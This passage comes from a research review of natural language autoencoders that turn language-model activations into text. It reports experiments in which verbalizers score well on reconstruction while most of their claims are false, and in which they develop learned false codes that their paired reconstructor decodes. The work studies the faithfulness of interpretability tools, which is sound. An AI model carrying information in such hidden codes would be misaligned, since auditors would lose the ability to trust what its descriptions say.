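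But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights had also been trained on the invented documents. A description that named the Oxford study might have come more from those weights than from the activation. It would still help an auditor, but it would not show what the activation contained. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish these two sources.

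### Training on false descriptions

Activations can be reconstructed well from descriptions that contain almost no true claims. In an experiment that Denamganaï discusses, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained autoencoders for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the descriptions that Claude supplied for the warm start. In the false version, Claude had to identify the important features of a text and then write something related but untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

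The first column of figures shows how well the reconstructor could rebuild activations from Claude's own descriptions after the warm start. The second shows how well the complete system could rebuild activations after reinforcement learning. For the last two columns, another Claude model split the verbalizer's descriptions of 1,000 texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

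| Warm start | FVE from Claude's text | Final FVE | Plausible claims, before reinforcement | Plausible claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3 per cent of the falsely trained system's claims were implausible, its final reconstruction score was only 0.02 below the control's. The control was also a weak baseline, because reinforcement learning raised its reconstruction score while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

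Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because the sentence used some of the limited space and gave the reconstructor no information. By contrast, the reconstructor can learn from a false sentence that varies with the activation.

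Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses about why false text can support such good reconstruction. The first is that a few true fragments account for most of it. Claude usually quoted the last token correctly even when it invented everything else, and so did the verbalizer trained on its texts. When Zhang and Turner kept only the paragraph about the last token in an ordinary warm start, the system still reached an FVE of 0.67. *Some observations about NLA explanations* had already reported that removing this paragraph harms reconstruction much more than removing the other two together. A sentence that quotes the token correctly but misdescribes its role can count as a false claim, so the figure of 99.3 per cent is less at odds with this hypothesis than it seems.

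The second hypothesis is that the falsehoods follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode. Suppose a sender describes a ball's elasticity on a scale from 0 to 4, but always reports the next value up, with 4 reported as 0. Every report is false, but a receiver that has learned the rule recovers the elasticity perfectly. If the sender encodes friction the same way in a second symbol, PosDis is still 1, because mutual information does not depend on what the symbols ordinarily mean.

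The two explanations could both be true. The last-paragraph run does not decide between them, because it shows only that the token paragraph is enough in an ordinary system. To distinguish them, one could delete the quoted token from the false descriptions, or give the false descriptions to a reconstructor trained only on true descriptions. If that reconstructor did nearly as well, the true fragments would be the better explanation.

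Dingeto tried such a swap on texts built from templates, where every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer developed false wording that its own reconstructor relied on. For the affected facts, 53 to 89 per cent of claims influenced the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, compared with 8 to 23 per cent with an independently trained one. True claims kept their influence after the swap. Reconstruction training alone can therefore produce learned codes of the second kind, at least in a small artificial system.

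Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from a released Qwen system, and the median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as substituting the description of another conversation did. These results are evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. Paraphrasing is a weaker test for a code made of false statements, because a false statement such as "the elasticity is 3" can still be decoded after translation into French.

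Zhang and Turner caution that they used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup. The claims about Opus 4.6 were far more accurate than those in their control, even though the FVE for Opus was lower, at 0.61. The exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. It is harder to dismiss the finding that good reconstruction doesn't ensure true descriptions, because the objective rewards only reconstruction.

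Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the same distinction between identifying an activation and describing it faithfully. The reconstruction test measures only whether a text is sufficient to identify the activation. If the reconstructor succeeds on new activations, the texts must carry information about them. Success doesn't show that the words carry that information in their ordinary meaning, and much the same was true of the agents that communicated about noise.

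### Changing one claim at a time

English can be addressable, meaning that one detail can be changed without changing the others. In "the user is a nurse in Leeds", one can replace the city and keep the occupation. A description of an activation has this property only if replacing the city in the text corresponds to changing the city, and nothing else, in the vector. Several experiments test parts of this condition.

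Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the verbalizer's text for the resulting vector contained "queen". With released autoencoders for four models, the text contained the target word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. In analogies where the added word's activation alone never produced the target, the combined vector still did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time, so the result was not just an association with the added word.

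The verbalizer therefore gives sensible outputs for sums and differences that were not in its training data. But the arithmetic may produce a vector close to the ordinary activation for "queen". A look-up table that named the nearest known word would then also pass, without any compositional structure. The experiment also uses single words, so it does not show whether one claim in a longer description can change while the others stay fixed.

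Denamganaï had an outside model change one claim in a description, for example from trademark to copyright, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from both versions. The reconstruction from the original description was closer to the true activation only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent interval, 47 to 73, includes chance. It was closer than reconstructions from descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The table shows how much each change increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation.

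| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One random word replaced | 0.05° |
| One claim changed | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, same meaning | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

A rewording that kept the meaning worsened the reconstruction about 30 times as much as changing a claim did. Single edits have little effect because the reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the activation, and replacing one token moves it only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. A perpendicular step of this size increases the error by 0.06 degrees.

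The 60.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes the verbalizer's original description is true. If many of its claims are false, as Zhang and Turner found for their own Qwen system, some edits will have replaced one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour the first. Checking each claim against the conversation and editing only the true ones would give a fairer test.

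Dingeto's audit does not depend on that assumption, since it tests only whether a claim affects the reconstruction. Changing the claim made a detectable difference to the reconstruction for about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released Qwen system. This is a lower bound, because the audit detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be 7 or 8 per cent. The share may be low partly because the activation often held little specific information for the verbalizer to report. Probes recovered specific facts from it about a third as well as they recovered the general topic.

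These experiments measure how far a reconstruction moves, but not whether it moves in the right direction. Even a shift of 1.6 degrees could be exactly the difference between trademark and copyright. One could test this by training separate linear probes on ordinary activations for several facts, such as the user's city and occupation. After the city in the description is edited, the city probe should give the new answer on the rebuilt vector, and the occupation probe's answer should stay the same. The reward experiment comes closest to this, since Opus 4.6 switched to odd numbers and still answered with a number every time, but we can learn very little from its answers about what else the edit changed.
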